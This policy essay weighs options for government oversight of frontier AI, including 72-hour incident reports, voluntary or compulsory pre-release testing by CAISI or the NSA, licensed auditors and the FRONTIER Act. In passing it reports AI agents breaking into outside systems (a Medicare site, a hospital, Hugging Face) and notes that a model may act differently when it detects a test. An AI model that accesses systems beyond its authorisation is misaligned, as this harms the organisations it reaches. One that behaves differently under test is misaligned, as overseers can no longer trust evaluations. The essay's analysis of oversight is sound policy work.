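Much of the disagreement disappears if a company makes two reports, one giving the few facts it has and marking what is uncertain, and another explaining the causes after a proper investigation. American cyber law is moving towards this model. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a proposed rule under which companies in critical industries would report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and add further reports as they learned more. The rule was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It mainly covers companies that suffer an attack, so a hospital would have to report that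 an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the agent's developer might not have to.

After its initial report, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice also updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Under a 72-hour version of this system, OpenAI would have contacted Services Australia by August 15. It could have written that one of its models had reached the Medicare statistics site on June 18 and opened files it should not have seen, that the company had no sign so far of access to patients' records, and that it was still investigating. The agency could have closed the site that week. OpenAI could then reasonably have sent its fuller findings on September 10, the date of its actual first email.

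A short first report also reduces the legal risk, because it contains facts about the victim's system and very little about who at the company made a mistake. But companies will still hesitate if a regulator can punish them for an honest error in a report they had to write in three days, so a two-stage rule needs to allow corrections. Research by the think tank GovAI, which Hoefer cites, also recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports.

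A company can notify a government early without also telling the public early. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent, and in computer security it is normal to keep a flaw secret for a short time while engineers repair it. Secrecy is harder to justify once the repair is finished. Under the federal practices, companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as The Vanguard USA reports. In California, the Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on critical safety incidents is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report may be short because the state defines such incidents narrowly.

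## What is it reasonable for a government to expect?

Officials, companies and campaigners largely agree that a government should be told quickly when a model has broken into somebody's systems. They disagree more about what it may ask for before anything goes wrong. Some want access to stay voluntary, while others want a law requiring it. Some would leave most of the checking to private auditors, and some think the power to approve models is the bigger danger.

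### The case for staying voluntary

The Trump administration prefers partnership, as Executive Order 14409 shows, and the president still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The best argument for this approach is that testers need help that a law can't easily compel. CAISI's team found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI chose to share design details and tools. Engineers who want the test to succeed will mention a weakness that lawyers answering a legal demand might leave out. Officials and companies can also revise an agreement in weeks, whereas Congress might take years to amend a statute. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations this way on a very small budget.

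Two proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI but keep the voluntary approach. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February, would write the center into law, MeriTalk reports. So would the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June. A future commerce secretary could then not simply abolish the center. The House draft would also authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's present budget, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the center's guidance would remain voluntary, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) explains, and a company could still refuse to give CAISI a model.

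One critic quoted by Roll Call thought even that draft went too far, objecting to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets.

### The case for a legal duty

OpenAI argued on September 9 that the risk of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Reuters, in The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*). It asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. The request also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", tests a model would have to go through before release, according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

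Under a voluntary system, a developer that waits for officials to finish testing loses sales to a rival that doesn't. A law requiring both to wait would remove that disadvantage. It would also still apply if a company's next chief executive cared less about safety.

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a more detailed proposal that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, made in July. The institute wants a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. It praises UK AISI's technical skill but points out that AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no link to a regulator that could act on its findings.

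Members of the House of Lords disagree about how to regulate AI. In a debate in June, one peer asked ministers whether they would require testing before deployment. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

Several American bills would require companies to give the government access to their models. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then offer security advice, which the company could ignore. A company that withheld its model would have seven days to withdraw it from sale and hand it over, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $36.5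 million, which a developer valued at hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would get 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. An older Senate bill would have the Department of Energy do the testing and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

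A legal duty can still fail to cover the incidents it is meant to address. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that attack began during a test.

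### The case for auditors

Private auditors can pay salaries that governments can't match, and they can work inside a company all year rather than just a few weeks before a launch. The government licenses the auditors and reads their reports, so it doesn't need to store any company's model weights.

Some states have already moved this way. California's governor signed two laws on independent evaluation and audits of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day OpenAI made its appeal. AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors. Illinois's frontier-model bill, SB 315, was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with the House draft.

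The most detailed federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and its work would also cover models the company uses only internally. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

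The obvious weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. The bill partly addresses this by licensing auditors, requiring them to be independent of the industry and letting the department revoke a licence if models the auditor approved prove unsafe. But auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless one would risk little more than its licence. Six months is also a long time between reports, given that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks of each other.

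Gottheimer doubts that auditors can replace officials, because auditors lack the capacity and the security clearances. An auditor without a clearance could not compare a model's hacking abilities with the NSA's secret list of weaknesses in American networks.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill calls for regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

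| Proposal | Who examines the models | Government access before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Warner's bill | The NSA | Compulsory, at least 21 days, with weights | Nobody, once the NSA has access |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Compulsory, 30 days plus up to 30 more | The NSA, if it meets its deadline |
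| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | None required | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | None described by Baker Botts | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### The case against gatekeepers

A government that can delay a product can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. Even if it never rejects a product, a few unexplained weeks of waiting can decide which company wins a contract. This worry is behind the James Madison Institute's warning about a "choke point". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, raised a related concern that companies outside the largest few could not see the rules. It helped lead September's appeal for the White House to publish its framework for that reason.

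Open-weight developers have a further reason for concern because they often give their models away, which leaves them less revenue to pay for audits, lawyers and staff with clearances. Critics close to the White House say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, an AFP report published by NDTV. OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models, and that governments should not use them to restrict open models.

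It also matters which agency reviews the models. The NSA is an intelligence service with an interest in breaking into foreign computers, and it would judge commercial products by secret criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may get into trouble at home if they submit models to the NSA, which could separate the American and foreign AI industries.

### Would companies cooperate anyway?

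The five companies that CAISI has named as partners, which include most of the leading American developers, have let officials test unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed. But companies have been much less forthcoming with foreign governments, and their record on broader promises is mixed. The export controls in June also make it hard to know how much of this year's cooperation was voluntary.

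A law matters most when a developer would otherwise refuse access or give testers only three days. Supporters of voluntary access can fairly reply that companies may then do no more than the law requires. Even so, officials can still negotiate deeper cooperation, as European officials do when they talk to companies before using formal powers.

### Are governments competent enough?

CAISI's budget is the best argument against making its reviews mandatory immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the strength of a mandatory review is limited by the staff who carry it out.

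British regulators have a similar problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, and that in February they told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that new powers would achieve little without more money and closer cooperation. Auditors may also be scarce. The *FRONTIER Act* would require the largest developers to hire an auditor, but only starting a year after the government had licensed one able to take on a client. It would also require annual reports on whether there were enough auditors to meet demand.

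Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is publicly known to have leaked a company's model, though most of their work is secret. UK AISI's accident in July strengthens the case for leaving weights on the developer's servers, but Warner's bill would move them to the NSA. The bill provides for a "secure environment" for testing, but its section on access does not limit how long the NSA may keep the weights or bar the agency from using the model in its own operations.

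### Could officials play favourites?

The June directive against Anthropic and the dispute over who chose OpenAI's partners give companies reason to worry about favouritism, although neither proves it. The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports has added to the concern. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

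These allegations are about chips and may prove unfounded. But the *FRONTIER Act* would give the same cabinet post the power to suspend AI models, so the act's safeguards need to work under a secretary whom companies distrust.

The safeguards are fairly strong on paper. The secretary would have to give at least a preliminary basis for an emergency order, describe any correction that would solve the problem and state when the order would end. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and see the information behind the order. The secretary would have to prove the case and decide within 30 days of the request. A first order could last at most 45 days. A longer one would need a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

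This procedure might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. The actual controls lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a first order, and courts generally could not review such an order until the secretary had issued a final one. But Anthropic would have learned the reasons for the order. The secretary would also have had to claim an imminent catastrophic risk, defined much as in Anthropic's draft, and the published evidence about the jailbreak does not come close to showing one.

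The bill makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from China, might still be able to use export controls. Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge first would better protect companies against political misuse, but it could delay action by hours in a real emergency. A short emergency order that a judge reviews within days would be a reasonable compromise.

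### Open-weight and foreign models

A government can test an open-weight model after release without permission, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. Access before release matters more and is harder to get.

An American law could require American open-weight developers to submit their models for review. It could also apply, at least formally, to foreign companies that do business in the United States. But a laboratory in China with no American offices or bank accounts could ignore any fines. If the rule slowed only domestic developers, users might switch to foreign models that no government had reviewed.

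Congress can control what the government itself uses. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and block agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would protect federal computers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same models.

Thresholds based on revenue create another gap. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a company that gave away a very dangerous model could be exempt. Rules based on what a model can do, which OpenAI prefers, make more sense here, though officials would have to test a model, or trust its developer, to learn whether the rules applied.

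### What a government owes in return

If governments expect early access and prompt answers, companies can fairly expect five things back.

Companies should get a written scope before testing starts that names the model version, the purpose of the tests, the level of access and every agency that will see the results. An agency that wants to use a model for defence or intelligence should ask for that separately. EU officials must already state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information, so these requirements would not be an unusual burden.

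AI companies and governments should each have a named contact who answers outside office hours. The *FRONTIER Act* would make large developers register three contacts, but it would not require the government to name any of its own. The slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach shows why the duty should apply to both sides.

Officials should handle a model at least as securely as its developer does. They should keep records of who used it, delete material on an agreed date and tell the company at once about a breach. A government that requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours should report its own at least as quickly.

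Officials also need a deadline. Warner's bill sets one for the company but not for the NSA's advice. Gottheimer's bill would allow a release if the government failed to finish its review on time. A short extension for a specific finding, approved by a senior official, would reduce the risk that an understaffed agency lets a dangerous model through.

Finally, officials should give reasons for their decisions. A developer cannot fix a flaw that officials refuse to describe, and an unexplained decision is hard to tell from a political favour. If part of the explanation is classified, officials can give that part to company staff with clearances and write an unclassified summary for everyone else.

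If a government fails to offer these things, a company has good grounds to limit voluntary access, but not to hide an incident or ignore a lawful order.

### The comparison with medicines

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the review of frontier models to the approval of drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA meets several of the duties above. After an initial 60-day check, it aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months and a priority application in six. If it turns a drug down, it tells the company what is wrong. The law restricts what the agency may reveal about trade secrets, and fees from the industry help pay for its reviewers. A similar fee on the largest AI developers could fund CAISI so that it did not rely entirely on Congress, provided that the fee did not depend on the result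 of the review.

An earlier stage of drug regulation is a closer match for AI. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its plans and safety data. It can start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold, which the agency must explain in writing. Gottheimer's bill would similarly let a company go ahead if it heard nothing back. The FDA's review takes place before the drug goes on sale, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI model can also harm outsiders before it is released.

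The comparison fails in other ways. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models. Reviewers know which disease a drug is meant to treat and can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, some of its users will try to misuse it, and it may behave differently if it detects a test. Scientists can judge some drugs by a fall in blood pressure, but they have no agreed measure of a safe model. Developers would also replace their models several times during a ten-month review.

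Critics of gatekeeping can also point to drug regulation. The public is likely to blame an official who approves a harmful drug, but patients rarely learn that a delayed drug would have saved them. Reviewers of AI models would have the same reason to be too cautious, and their delays would leave hospitals and banks less secure while they waited for better security tools.

### Independent assessors for the NSA

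In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes a way to improve the existing US scheme while keeping it voluntary. She objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She also points out that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

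Under her proposal, federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the models, but government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside organisations run these centers for the government, which has 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The centers can recruit specialists more easily than an agency can, and some already have secure facilities. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

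The published criteria are the stronger half of the plan. They would let a rural hospital or a water company see whether it qualified, let a rejected applicant challenge the decision, and make it harder for officials to favour a friend. Officials could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the secret hacking tests.

The assessors would solve only part of the independence problem. Liu wants them to be designated by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center that depends on the department for most of its work may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that it is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a similar center under the Commerce Department. That would make the assessors somewhat more independent of the NSA, but perhaps not of the White House.

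Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because these centers already have staff and contracts. In a 30-day review with 20 days for the main tests, an assessor who needed three days to set up and four to write a report could reduce the testing to 13 days. In a 14-day review, there would be no time left for testing. Much less time would be lost if the assessor worked alongside officials and shared their access. Better still, the assessor could check the benchmark before any company submitted a model, without using any review time.

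### Where the positions meet

The parties to this debate agree on more than their arguments suggest. Even the James Madison Institute cited early access for CAISI approvingly. OpenAI, Anthropic, the sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, all support incident reporting. Cantwell's principles also include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

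The new Congress will probably not settle the remaining disputes quickly, because President Trump can veto its bills. Trahan is already reworking the *FRONTIER Act* to let states keep stricter rules, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

| | What most positions accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | For the most capable models, a qualified outside tester should see the company's safety results and test the model itself, with safeguards reduced where the question requires it. | Whether the tester should be the NSA, a civilian agency or a private auditor, whether access should be compulsory, and whether anyone outside the company should hold the weights. |
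| Time | Testing should start early enough to change the release, and the review should have an end date. | Whether it should last two weeks, 30 days or 60, and whether a company may release the model if the government is late. |
| Response | A company should report serious incidents promptly and explain what it will do about serious findings. Officials should explain their conclusions. | Whether officials may block a release, whether a judge must agree first, and how much the public should see. |
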